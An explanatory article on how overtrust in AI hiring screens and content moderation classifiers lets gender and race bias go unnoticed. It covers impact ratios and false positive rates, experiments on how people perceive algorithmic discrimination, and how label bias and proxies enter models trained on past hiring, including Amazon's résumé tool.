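# How overtrust in AI hiring and content moderation systems hides gender and race bias

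## What do these systems decide, and how can their bias stay hidden?

Employers use AI screening software to sort job applicants before a recruiter looks at them, and social media companies use similar software to sort posts. The software scores each application or post, and the score largely determines whether the applicant gets an interview or the post stays up. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. On social media, machines now make most moderation decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). The Board is a body of human rights experts that reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

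A hiring model may pass over women more often than equally able men, and a moderation model may flag harmless posts by Black users more often than harmless posts by white users. This bias is hidden when the people who rely on the system do not see it. Overtrust, which means giving the output more weight than its tested accuracy and fairness justify, makes that more likely because a recruiter or platform manager then sees little reason to check.

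### How a hiring tool screens applicants

The vendor pymetrics screened applicants for 156 employers in the data that Bommasani and colleagues analyzed, and its process follows the usual order of steps. After a person applies for a job, the employer sends them to the vendor's website to play 12 or 16 short games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model converts the gameplay into a score between 0 and 1. The result is "recommend" if the score is above 0.5 and "do not recommend" if it is below. The employer then decides whom to interview.

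Each position drew 2,404 applications on average, far more than a hiring team can read. Employers therefore typically reject without review the roughly 42% of applications that the tool does not recommend. The human in the loop, a person who reviews or can change the tool's decision, mostly sees applicants who pass. If an employer raised the passing threshold to 0.6, more people would fail even though neither they nor the model had changed.

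Other tools read résumés or score recorded video interviews. The sequence of score, cut-off and human look is much the same.

### How a platform sorts posts

A moderation classifier estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, such as a ban on hate speech. Meta's classifiers also factor in how severe the violation would be and how fast the post is spreading. Depending on the result, the system leaves the post up, removes it or queues it for a human reviewer. A user whose post is removed can appeal.

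Appeals are not always reviewed by a person. In one case the Oversight Board examined, Meta's system removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier score. Meta had temporarily lowered its confidence thresholds when the conflict began in 2023. With the lower thresholds, the system removed more posts that broke the rules, but also many that did not.

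### Classifiers and language models

A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories. Developers build it from examples that each carry a training label, such as "hired" or "offensive". A computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the model then applies the same patterns to new cases. This procedure doesn't check whether the labels were right. If the people who labeled posts were too quick to call one group's speech offensive, a model that reproduces their labels exactly will get a perfect score on a test that uses those labels.

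The choice of label also determines what the model measures. For each client, pymetrics used the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The resulting model could distinguish people who resembled the existing staff from people who did not. Bommasani and colleagues had no data to determine whether this was the same as distinguishing good workers from bad ones.

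The developer of a large language model (LLM) trains it on very large amounts of text, then trains it further to follow instructions. An employer can give the model a résumé and a job advertisement and ask for a rating out of ten, and a platform can give it a rule and a post and ask whether the post breaks the rule. Neither needs labeled examples of its own. But the employer writes only the instructions, and the standard behind the rating also comes partly from whatever associations the model absorbed in training. LLM ratings can also change when someone rewords the request or even repeats it, whereas a pymetrics model gave the same gameplay the same score every time. In practice, LLMs and classifiers overlap, since a company can train an LLM further on its own labels and use it as a classifier.

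### Measuring a gap

The basic measure in hiring is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the tool recommends or the employer advances. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group gives the impact ratio. Under a rule of thumb in the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces job discrimination law, an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counted as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 1978). In December 2026 the agency approved a final rule rescinding those guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), but the measures are also used outside them. New York City's consumer and worker protection agency, DCWP (2023), requires audits of hiring tools to include selection rates by race or ethnicity and by sex.

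Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool recommends 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42, so the impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, which is below 0.8.

A gap like this could still be luck, so the next step is a significance test. The one that Bommasani and colleagues use compares the gap with the variation to expect if both groups really had the same chance. The tool recommended 102 of the 200 applicants, a pooled rate of 0.51, which gives:

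z = (0.42 − 0.60) / √(0.51 × 0.49 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ −2.5

The minus sign only shows that the women's rate is lower. If there were no underlying difference, a z statistic further from zero than 1.96 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The example meets both criteria, so it counts as adverse impact.

Statistical significance depends heavily on the size of the pool. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women pass, the ratio is even lower, at 0.67, but z is only about −0.9, so the gap could easily be chance. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and pass rates of 60% and 54%, the ratio is 0.90, well above the threshold, while z is beyond −8. The two-part test finds no adverse impact in the larger pool, although 600 fewer women than men passed. The 1978 guidelines allowed for such cases, because a smaller difference could still count if it was both statistically and practically significant.

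In moderation the central measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that the system flags or removes. It is easy to confuse with the share of removals that were mistakes. If 100 of 10,000 posts break a rule, a classifier might catch 90 of them and also remove 2% of the 9,900 harmless posts. Its false positive rate is only 2%, but it has removed 198 harmless posts and 90 harmful ones, so more than two-thirds of its removals are mistakes. To look for bias, researchers compare the false positive rates of different groups, and they depend on somebody's labels to know which posts were harmless.

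### A gap is not yet discrimination

The figures of 60 and 42 could have more than one explanation. Perhaps the job requires a forklift license, 60 of the men and 42 of the women hold one, and the tool recommends exactly the license holders. Or perhaps men and women are equally qualified, and the tool marks down anyone who attended a women's college. The college is then a proxy, a feature that reveals group membership without naming it. The selection rates, the impact ratio and the z statistic are the same in both cases.

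Telling them apart takes evidence about the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the question for any screening device under US civil rights law is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The 1978 guidelines turned that question into a procedure. Under them, a selection method with adverse impact was considered discriminatory unless the employer had validated it or met a related exception. The employer could validate a method by showing that scores go along with job performance, that the test samples the actual work, or that it measures a characteristic important to doing the work well. Even if a method was valid, the employer was supposed to choose another that served it about equally well and had less adverse impact, if there was one.

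The forklift license requirement could still be unfair, because the employer might not need the license or could train people in a week. This reasoning belongs to the legal theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. Showing that a tool responds to sex or race itself requires different evidence, such as paired applications that are identical except for the name.

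Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the same purpose. They note that adverse impact can be enough to open an investigation but does not make an employer's conduct illegal. Equal recommendation rates don't prove that a tool is fair, either. If the women in a pool are better qualified than the men and the tool recommends both at the same rate, the women have grounds for complaint even though the impact ratio is 1.0.

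### Why the bias stays out of sight

A wrong recommendation shows up in the employer's records as a poor interview or a poor hire, but a wrong rejection usually leaves no trace. Say the employer in the example interviews the 102 applicants whom the tool recommended, hires 20 and is happy with them. The tool appears to work, but the employer has no record of how the other 98 would have done, because nobody interviewed them.

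Moderation leaves somewhat better evidence of its mistakes than hiring does, because users can notice that a post is gone and object. The Oversight Board reports that in February 2024 alone, Meta received more than seven million appeals from people whose posts had been removed under its hate speech rules. But many people never appeal, and when an automated system wrongly rejects an appeal, the platform records the mistake as a confirmed decision.

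Applicants and users cannot make the comparison either. Each of the 58 women who failed the screen learns only her own result, not that 60% of the men passed. A user whose post is removed rarely knows whether the same words would have stayed up on someone else's account. Burrows warns that hiring systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

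Someone with access to all the results would still need to know people's race and gender to check for bias. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for 59.8% of applicants and gender for 52.0%, partly because each employer decided whether the vendor could ask. Bommasani and colleagues also had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, so they expect their figures to understate the problem. Official data are becoming scarcer too. The EEOC voted 2–1 in December 2026 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Those reports covered employees, not applicants, and seldom proved discrimination on their own, but investigators often looked at them first. The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, has argued that it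 can still subpoena such data when it needs them.

Commercial secrecy can also keep bias hidden. Bommasani and colleagues worked under a non-disclosure agreement, could not see how pymetrics had developed its models, and knew of no workable way to get comparable data from any other vendor. They also worry that their findings will make vendors less willing to share.

### Overtrust, automation bias and reasonable reliance

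Relying on a machine is often sensible, because a recruiter who ignores an accurate tool makes worse decisions than one who follows it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes two kinds of inappropriate reliance: misuse, when people rely on automation where they should not, and disuse, when they reject automation that could do the job.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe trust as an attitude and reliance as behavior; a person may doubt a system and still have to use it. They define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice, and appropriate reliance as being able to tell right advice from wrong and acting on the difference.

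Overtrust means trusting a system more than its test results justify, and an average result can mislead. Suppose a tool judges 90% of 1,000 applicants correctly. If 900 of them belong to one group and the tool judges 92% of those correctly, it judges only 72% of the other 100 correctly. An employer who treats every score as 90% reliable is overtrusting the tool for the smaller group, and can't see this from the overall figure.

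Automation bias is narrower than overtrust. It is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in aviation and monitoring tasks, automation bias has led people to miss problems that a system failed to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. A moderator shows automation bias by confirming the removal of a post as hateful when the thread makes plain that the author was quoting an insult to condemn it. An employer who buys a screening tool without asking how it performs for different groups is overtrusting it, but this is not automation bias because the employer had no contrary evidence to ignore.

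Experimenters detect over-reliance by asking people for a judgment, showing them the machine's advice and letting them change their minds. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a paper from 2025, separates four outcomes:

| First judgment | Machine's advice | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct AI reliance |
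| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Incorrect self-reliance |

When the person and the machine agree from the start, the experiment can't measure reliance. All four rows matter, because a reviewer who overrode every recommendation would catch every error but also reject every correct recommendation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise argues that a test of whether people catch an AI's errors must also check whether they leave correct output alone.

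This method needs a judgment made before the person sees the system's output, which hiring and moderation rarely provide. A recruiter who opens a ranked list sees the ranking before forming a view of anyone on it, and often no human assesses the applicants below the threshold. Any overtrust in those rejections lies with whoever decided that a low score was enough to reject someone, and counting how often recruiters change their minds will not detect it.

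## Why do people take a machine's judgement to be objective?

An employer may use software to reject low-scoring applicants simply because it is cheap, but many people also believe that software is less likely than a recruiter to discriminate. This belief gives them a reason not to look for bias. Psychologists usually test for this belief by telling two groups the same story about an unequal decision, with a person making the decision in one version and an algorithm making it in the other.

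A recruiter can think a tool is fair and still overrule it about a particular applicant, so whether people follow the tool's advice is a separate question.

### From equal rules to a fault in the candidates

People who take a machine's judgement to be objective start from the idea that an algorithm treats everyone alike. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people were less likely to see bias in a gender or racial disparity when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. Their participants, including members of stigmatized groups, thought that algorithms ignore individual characteristics and apply the same rules to everybody.

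This is often true, as it was of the pymetrics models, but one rule can still affect two groups differently. If a tool deducts a point for each year that any applicant has spent out of paid work, women lose more points on average because more of them have stayed home with small children.

People also think algorithms are more accurate and less emotional than humans. *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2022) reports seven studies in which these two beliefs led people to assume that algorithms discriminate less. The belief about emotion is fair, since software can't dislike an applicant. Accuracy is less reassuring, because a model can accurately predict biased labels.

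An algorithm also seems less capable of ill will than a person. When a company turns down a qualified woman, there is nearly always a possible innocent explanation, such as her experience or her "fit" with the team. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) argues that observers accept the innocent explanation more readily if the decision-maker seems incapable of ill will.

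If people assume that an algorithm applied the same rule to everyone and that nobody meant any harm, they are left to explain an unequal result by differences between the candidates. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that people did draw this conclusion. Seeing bias less readily in algorithms led them to endorse stereotypes about the group that did worse and made them less willing to act against the outcome. This would hide bias effectively, because people would treat the disparity as evidence against the group it harmed.

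The support for this last step is mixed, though. In one of their studies, Bigman and colleagues told participants about a company whose screening had kept women out, then asked whether men are statistically better at math than women. Average agreement was about 20 out of 100 whether an algorithm or a person had done the screening. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single exploratory question, and participants had already read that the screening was at fault, so they had little reason to blame the women. Still, people can judge an algorithm less harshly without thinking any worse of the people it rejects.

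The belief that machines are objective is older than computers. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, connect it with what the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison called mechanical objectivity, the idea that a machine records the world free of human values and interests. People once believed this of photographs and X-rays, even though a photographer chooses where to point the camera. The developer of a hiring tool likewise chooses the examples, the labels and often the cut-off.

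### How much difference the algorithm makes

Bigman and colleagues recruited almost 4,000 people for their eight main studies. Most of the participants read about AeonTech, an invented software company that hires almost no women. Either a human resources (HR) specialist or an algorithm gives each application one to five stars, and only the best-rated applications reach the hiring committee. In both versions women systematically get fewer stars than men. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100, with these averages:

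| What participants rated | Algorithm | HR specialist |
|---|---|---|
| The decisions were objective | 51 | 25 |
| The decisions discriminated against women | 80 | 89 |
| Prejudice lay behind the decisions | 54 | 72 |
| Moral outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 |
| The company is liable for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 |

The first three rows come from one study with 230 usable responses, the fourth from another with 770, and the last from a study of 225 men. The differences are a matter of degree. People who read about the algorithm mostly agreed that it discriminated, and they rated its objectivity only at the middle of the scale. They were less sure that prejudice was behind the discrimination, and this lower certainty statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage.

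The outrage result appeared only after the researchers enlarged their sample. The first 240 participants showed no significant difference, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit about 800 in total. Adding people after a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely, but five further studies showed the same pattern. In one, with 1,503 people roughly representative of the UK population, the gap was small, at 0.26 standard deviations. In two studies of race discrimination, it was 0.39 and 0.80.

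Knowing about AI did not stop people from judging a biased program more leniently than a biased person. Bigman and colleagues asked technology staff at five Norwegian companies to imagine that either a program or a man named Mr. Davie had been in charge of hiring programmers at their own company and had marked down any résumé containing the word "women's". Among the 155 who passed an attention check, average outrage was 6.16 out of 7 for the program and 6.60 for Mr. Davie. Those who said they knew little about AI reacted about equally to both. The gap appeared among those who reported average knowledge and was widest among those who reported the most. Because the workers rated their own knowledge, the results may partly reflect confidence, but they count against the idea that only naive people are more lenient toward a program.

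Two other studies found that perceived prejudice affects the outrage but isn't the only thing that does. In the first, participants learned who had written the discriminatory software. If it came from a company known as hostile to women, they were about as outraged as they were at a human recruiter (5.83 and 5.85 out of 7). If women had founded and managed the company and it paid both sexes equally, outrage fell to 4.96, although the software did the same thing. In the second, some participants read that the algorithm formed tastes and opinions "just like a human", while others read that it was a mathematical process. The humanlike description made people see more prejudice but didn't make them angrier, perhaps because, as Bigman and colleagues suggest, it also made them more trusting and forgiving.

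The lower liability rating can be defended, because participants had read that the lawsuit required proof of discriminatory intent, and it is reasonable to doubt that software has any. Bigman and colleagues do not call the weaker outrage irrational either. But a tool can disadvantage women without anyone intending it, which is why the theory of disparate impact does not require intent. Someone who considers only the lack of motive will not ask whether the tool measures what the job requires.

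### Applicants who expect prejudice

People who expect discrimination have a practical reason to prefer a machine. Jago and Laurin found that participants were more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them when they thought someone might discriminate against them. Pethig and Kroenung looked at this preference among women in three online studies with 1,107 participants in total.

In the first study, unemployed participants could earn a 50-cent bonus if an evaluator rated their chances of finding work above those of another, randomly chosen participant. They could pick an algorithm or a human research assistant as the evaluator. Among the women, 66% picked the algorithm when the assistant was a man, compared with 39% when the assistant was a woman. There were only 76 women in the study, but the difference was statistically significant. The 42 men mostly picked the algorithm in either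 case.

In the second study, 164 women and 226 men imagined applying for a dream job. Among the women, 46% chose the algorithm over a man and 25% chose it over a woman. The difference among men was smaller and not clearly distinguishable from chance. Pethig and Kroenung recruited extra participants for this study because the planned sample had shown no significant effect among women.

In the second study, more than half of the women chose the human evaluator over the algorithm even when the human was a man. This pattern reflects a wish to avoid a particular kind of evaluator more than a liking for algorithms. The third study, about an internal promotion, is consistent with this. Pethig and Kroenung identify one reason for the women's preference as their perception of how objective the algorithm was compared with the human. A woman can reasonably prefer a tool to a manager she distrusts without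 believing the tool is unbiased, but she cannot check whether it will treat her better.

Learning that algorithms can copy human prejudice may not weaken the preference. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 716 people to judge a hiring algorithm that discriminated against Black applicants. Some of them read that such algorithms learn from past human decisions and can perpetuate the biases in them. The explanation made little or no difference. In nearly every case, participants already thought the algorithm unfair and untrustworthy, which may have left little room for the explanation to change their views.

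When Lima and colleagues also told some participants about the history of injustice in hiring, White participants became more critical of the algorithm, while participants from racial minorities came to see it as fairer and trusted it more. The researchers' explanation is that a reminder of how biased people have been makes the machine look better by comparison. If they are right, a campaign against prejudiced recruiters could end up promoting software with the same prejudice.

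### When people distrust the machine

Researchers have studied the opposite reaction, algorithm aversion, just as much. This is the tendency to reject an algorithm in favor of human judgment even when the algorithm may be better. Pethig and Kroenung reviewed 17 studies and found that people regularly preferred relying on humans, especially after seeing an algorithm fail and in tasks that seemed subjective or moral. Experts resisted algorithms more than laypeople did.

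Many people see hiring as a subjective task. In one of the AeonTech studies, participants rated résumé screening before they heard of any discrimination. They found it less acceptable for an algorithm to do the screening than for an HR specialist (57 against 73 out of 100), and they were angrier at the company that used the algorithm (24 against 11). News of the discrimination then raised their anger at that company by less, but from a higher starting point, so anger at the two companies ended up about level, at 65 and 60. An employer that replaces recruiters with software can't count on facing less public anger when discrimination comes to light.

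People can also judge the same decision more harshly when it comes from a machine. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy Than Identical Human Assessments*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed participants a series of loan applicants with predictions of who would repay. Some participants saw unbiased predictions and others saw predictions biased against women. In each group, some were told the predictions came from a statistical model and others that the same predictions came from a human analyst. Participants rated the model as less accurate and less fair than the analyst. The gap appeared after one mistake and grew when the mistakes systematically disadvantaged women. Participants judged a biased analyst about as favorably as an unbiased model.

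They also found the model harder to interpret, which is a double standard. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) point out that recruiters routinely make decisions without explaining how they evaluated candidates, and are often as much of a black box as an algorithm.

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, is the most direct challenge to the AeonTech research, which Bigman also led. Across four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought sexism was a stronger motive when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did the same thing, the reverse of the AeonTech result on nearly the same question. The AeonTech findings rest on more studies, but people's view of an algorithm's motives evidently isn't fixed.

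In nine experiments for *People See More of Their Biases in Algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024), people rated such things as Uber drivers or Airbnb listings, according to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*. Participants then judged how far factors such as race, gender or age had influenced their own ratings, or those of an algorithm trained on those ratings. They saw more bias in the algorithm's decisions, even when these were identical to their own and they had a financial incentive to answer honestly.

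This finding is mostly compatible with Bonezzi and Ostinelli's. Participants saw as much bias in other people's decisions as in the algorithm's. They saw less only in their own, and this effect was strongest among those generally most prone to overlook their own biases. Participants were also more willing to correct biased decisions when they thought an algorithm had made them. A recruiter who won't admit to favoring men might therefore recognize that bias in a model trained on their own choices, if someone shows them what the model does.

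### What decides which reaction people have

Whether people take a machine's judgement to be objective depends largely on whether they see it make mistakes. In the loan experiment, participants saw the errors and immediately turned against the model. Bonezzi and Ostinelli's participants judged disparities, which are easier to explain away than a visible error about a particular person. Employers are mostly in a similar position to this second group, because they seldom find out about mistaken rejections and so rarely see the errors that make people suspicious of algorithms.

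A clear account of unequal treatment has a similar effect to a visible mistake. In 2018 Austria's public employment service published the specifications of an algorithm that predicted unemployed people's chances of finding work. The algorithm gave women lower chances than men with the same characteristics. Pethig and Kroenung recount that Austrian media ran headlines about a sexist algorithm for weeks. The documentation showed the different treatment, so nobody had to guess at a motive. Most vendors of hiring tools publish no comparable documentation.

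People's reactions to a biased algorithm also depend on how the bias is explained. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) found, in four experiments and one existing dataset, that racial minorities, women and older adults responded more negatively to a company when its algorithm seemed to sort people into social categories the way humans do. It seemed to do so when the bias was attributed to a proxy or to unrepresentative training data, but not when it was attributed to a statistical classification rule, even though such a rule can also disadvantage a group. An applicant might therefore resent a tool that marks down graduates of a women's college but accept one that reaches the same result by a formula that sounds neutral.

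Whether people prefer an algorithm also depends on the alternative. They may well choose software over a manager who might be prejudiced, but are likely to want a person if they expect a thoughtful reader. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), 64% of participants preferred that an algorithm decide how much they earned, yet people were happier with the decisions that humans made, according to Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* Asking people whether they want an algorithm is therefore a poor way to learn whether they think it is fair.

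### How vendors encourage the belief

Companies that sell hiring software have an obvious interest in contrasting biased people with neutral machines. Bigman and colleagues observe that an employer might appear fairer by emphasizing the algorithm's role, and that "blaming the algorithm" could protect the employer's reputation if something goes wrong. They warn that this could also make discrimination feel more permissible. In the study of the software's makers, people forgave a discriminatory product more easily when it came from a company with a good record on women, which suggests another selling point. A diverse development team may well build better software, but the team's makeup can't replace selection rates as evidence that the software is fair.

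*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) examined the websites and other public statements of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments of job applicants. Many of the companies advertised their tools as a remedy for bias but disclosed little about how they had built or validated them. Vendors that named a concrete standard typically cited the four-fifths rule. Passing that test has some value, but a tool can pass it and still measure nothing relevant to the job.

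HireVue, a US vendor of recorded video interviews, went further than most vendors in presenting its product as a measuring tool. Its software scored applicants on their facial movements, what they said and how they said it. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's practices were unfair and deceptive. In January 2021 the company announced it had dropped facial analysis from its new assessments. It said language analysis had improved so much that the visual data no longer added significant value.

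By HireVue's own account, the facial expressions its system tracked on camera contributed little to its predictions. The company did not admit bias, and it went on scoring what applicants said, but its explanation is awkward for anyone who had taken the facial scores as objective. Employers had been receiving results that looked precise, and that precision was no evidence that applicants' expressions were worth measuring.

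### Language models and moderation

Most of these experiments describe an algorithm that gives stars or scores. An LLM can also justify its rating in fluent prose, which might make the rating seem more objective or less so. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that people take an LLM's answers as neutral because the answers have an encyclopedic tone, often refer to "studies" and come from a speaker with no visible race, gender or class. This is an argument about design, not an experimental result, but it fits with the role of perceived motive in the AeonTech studies.

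Ordinary prejudice seems to return when a machine is given an identity. Cui and Yasseri (2026) had people solve a puzzle in teams of three, and a manager then awarded one member a small bonus. Participants who missed out reacted more negatively when the manager was an AI presented as female, although the decision was the same. Machines may therefore seem neutral partly because they have no face or name.

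None of the experiments above dealt with moderated posts, so their results may not carry over to moderation. Lima and colleagues note that social media users hold quite different theories about the algorithms that run their feeds, with some seeing a rational assistant and others a system that marginalizes people like them. There are also reasons to expect more distrust than in hiring. Whether a post is hateful often depends on who is speaking and to whom, so applying a rule without regard to the people involved seems like a flaw in moderation, even though it seems fair in hiring. A user whose joke is removed also knows what the joke meant and can tell that the system made a mistake, whereas a rejected applicant can rarely be sure there was one.

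## How does a model trained on past hiring decisions learn their bias?

Developers often train hiring models on records of whom the employer hired before. If managers made those decisions unfairly, the model can repeat the unfairness even though nobody programmed it to. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) sets out the analysis that later work builds on, and *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) explained it to the EEOC a year earlier. Training treats past decisions as correct, so if an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those rejections may learn to reject women or Black applicants.

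Bias can enter through the labels, proxies, missing information about rejected applicants, and the model's effect on later data.

### Label bias

Label bias is systematic error in the training labels that falls more heavily on one group. In hiring, it usually arises when a manager rejects a qualified applicant for a bad reason. The applicant's record is then labeled "not hired", just like the record of someone who couldn't do the job.

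Suppose 100 men and 100 women once applied to an employer, and 50 in each group were qualified. The managers hired 40 of the qualified men, 20 of the qualified women and nobody else. A developer trains a model on these 200 records, which show whether each applicant was qualified and also contain a proxy that reveals gender. The model's best estimate for any applicant is the share of similar past applicants whom the managers hired:

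| Past applicants | Number | Hired | Model's prediction | Recommended at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | All 50 |
| Qualified women | 50 | 20 | 0.4 | None |
| Unqualified men | 50 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Unqualified women | 50 | 0 | 0 | None |

Given the same pool again, the model recommends 50 men and no women, a more unequal result than the managers' own decisions. The managers' impact ratio was 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, and the model's is zero. The prediction of 0.4 correctly estimates how often these managers hired a qualified woman. The extra harm comes from the cut-off, which turns a 40% chance of being hired into a certain rejection.

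Blum and Stangl (2019) prove a general version of this in *Recovering from Biased Data*. In their model of label bias, some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels flip to negative. As long as positive labels still outnumber negative ones among the group's qualified members, the model that fits the data best accepts all of those members. Once negative labels are the majority, it rejects them all. In the example, the threshold is 25 of the 50 qualified women. If the managers had hired 26, the model would have predicted 0.52 and recommended all 50, making it fairer than the managers. If they had hired 24, it would have recommended none. A small difference in how biased the managers were can therefore determine whether the model removes their bias or rejects every qualified woman.

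Training the model to predict something other than past hiring decisions may not reduce the bias. As Barocas and Selbst pointed out, "good employee" has no single definition, so somebody has to choose a measurable substitute, and each choice can affect groups differently. If the substitute is performance ratings, for example, and a supervisor underrates disabled staff, the records will show disabled staff performing worse, with no sign that the ratings were wrong.

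### Why the biased model tests well

Developers normally test a model by comparing its predictions with past decisions that they kept out of the training data. Suppose the held-out records follow the same pattern as the 200 above. The biased model's predictions match the managers' decisions on the 40 men they hired, the 30 qualified women they rejected and all 100 unqualified applicants. They differ on the other 10 qualified men and 20 qualified women, so 170 of the 200 predictions match, or 85%.

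A model that recommends every qualified person matches the managers' decisions on the 60 people they hired and the 100 unqualified applicants they rejected. It differs on the 10 qualified men and 30 qualified women they turned down, so it scores 160 out of 200, or 80%. The test marks the fair model wrong for recommending those 30 women and the biased model right for rejecting them.

If the developer tested both models against who was actually qualified, the fair model would score 100% and the biased one 75%. But real records contain degrees, job titles, dates and the managers' decisions, and rarely show who was qualified.

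*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) shows that when recruiters are biased and perfectly consistent, a model trained on their choices copies the bias exactly. The model fits the historical data very well, and neither cross-validation nor fresh data from the same recruiters reveals the bias. The models that could correct the most bias fit past decisions comparatively badly, so an engineer who rejects models with poor test scores will tend to reject them.

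An employer who hears that a tool is 85% accurate may reasonably take this as evidence that it works, and overtrust it. If the employer has records of applicants' gender, it could see the problem immediately by comparing each gender's selection rate, which are 50% and zero.

### Proxies, and why deleting the column does not remove them

If the developer could remove every trace of gender from the example, the model could not tell qualified men from qualified women. It would predict (40 + 20) / 100 = 0.6 for each of them and recommend all 100 of them, even though the labels would be just as biased as before.

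Deleting the gender column may not remove the bias, because other parts of a record can also reveal gender. Suppose 30 of the 50 qualified women list a women's organization on their résumés, no men do, and the managers hired women at the same rate whether they listed one or not. Without the gender column, the model still predicts a hiring probability of 12/30 = 0.4 for these 30 women and rejects them. It can't distinguish the other 20 qualified women from the 50 qualified men. The managers hired 48 of these 70 people, so the model predicts 0.69 for each of them and recommends them all. It therefore recommends 50 men and 20 women, for an impact ratio of 0.4, which is worse than the managers' 0.5.

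Many weak clues can together reveal a person's group. In an example adapted from a blog post by Stucchio (2016), a data set contains 28 yes-or-no details, each true of 40% of one group and 10% of another. On average, about 11 of the details are true of a member of the first group and about 3 of a member of the second. If the details are independent of one another, counting how many are true of each person puts about 97% of people in the right group. A résumé model may use thousands of such details.

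Stucchio also points out that a model gives weight to a group of proxies only if doing so improves its predictions. If managers had treated qualified men and women alike, membership in a women's chess club would not help predict who got hired, and the model would not mark it down. In the example, membership lowers the score because the managers' decisions depended on gender.

Cofone (2019) concludes in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that blocking information about protected groups will rarely protect them, because other information takes its place. Removing all the proxies would often remove much of the useful data too. Barocas and Selbst describe how Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would soon quit, found that one of the best predictors was the distance between home and workplace. Because American neighborhoods are racially segregated, distance can also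 reveal race. Evolv dropped it, while other companies went on using it. Unlike the women's club, commuting distance may predict something the employer cares about. Barocas and Selbst found no obvious rule for how useful a feature must be to justify how much it reveals.

Other features predict past success for reasons that have little to do with the work. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) mentions an audit of a résumé-screening model that gave the most weight to being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. Someone reviewing the list of inputs would not have found "race" or "gender" on it.

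### What happened with Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known case of a hiring model learning bias comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. In 2014, a team at Amazon's engineering hub in Edinburgh began building software to review résumés and rate candidates from one to five stars. The team grew to about a dozen people. One source said the goal was to feed in 100 résumés and get back the top five, whom Amazon would hire. The team also wanted software that could search the web for people worth recruiting.

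The engineers built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data were résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. Dastin does not report exactly which outcome the models predicted, so it's unclear how closely the case matches the worked example, where the label is a manager's decision to hire.

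By 2015 Amazon had realized that the system did not score men and women alike for technical jobs such as software development. It penalized résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges, which the sources did not name. The system gave little weight to common technical skills, such as writing various kinds of code, because so many applicants had them. According to one source, it instead favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

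Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but thousands of other terms remained that could act as proxies. The sources said there was no guarantee that the models would not find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. A developer can neutralize "women's" by hand, but it's much harder to decide what to do about "executed", an ordinary word that men use more often.

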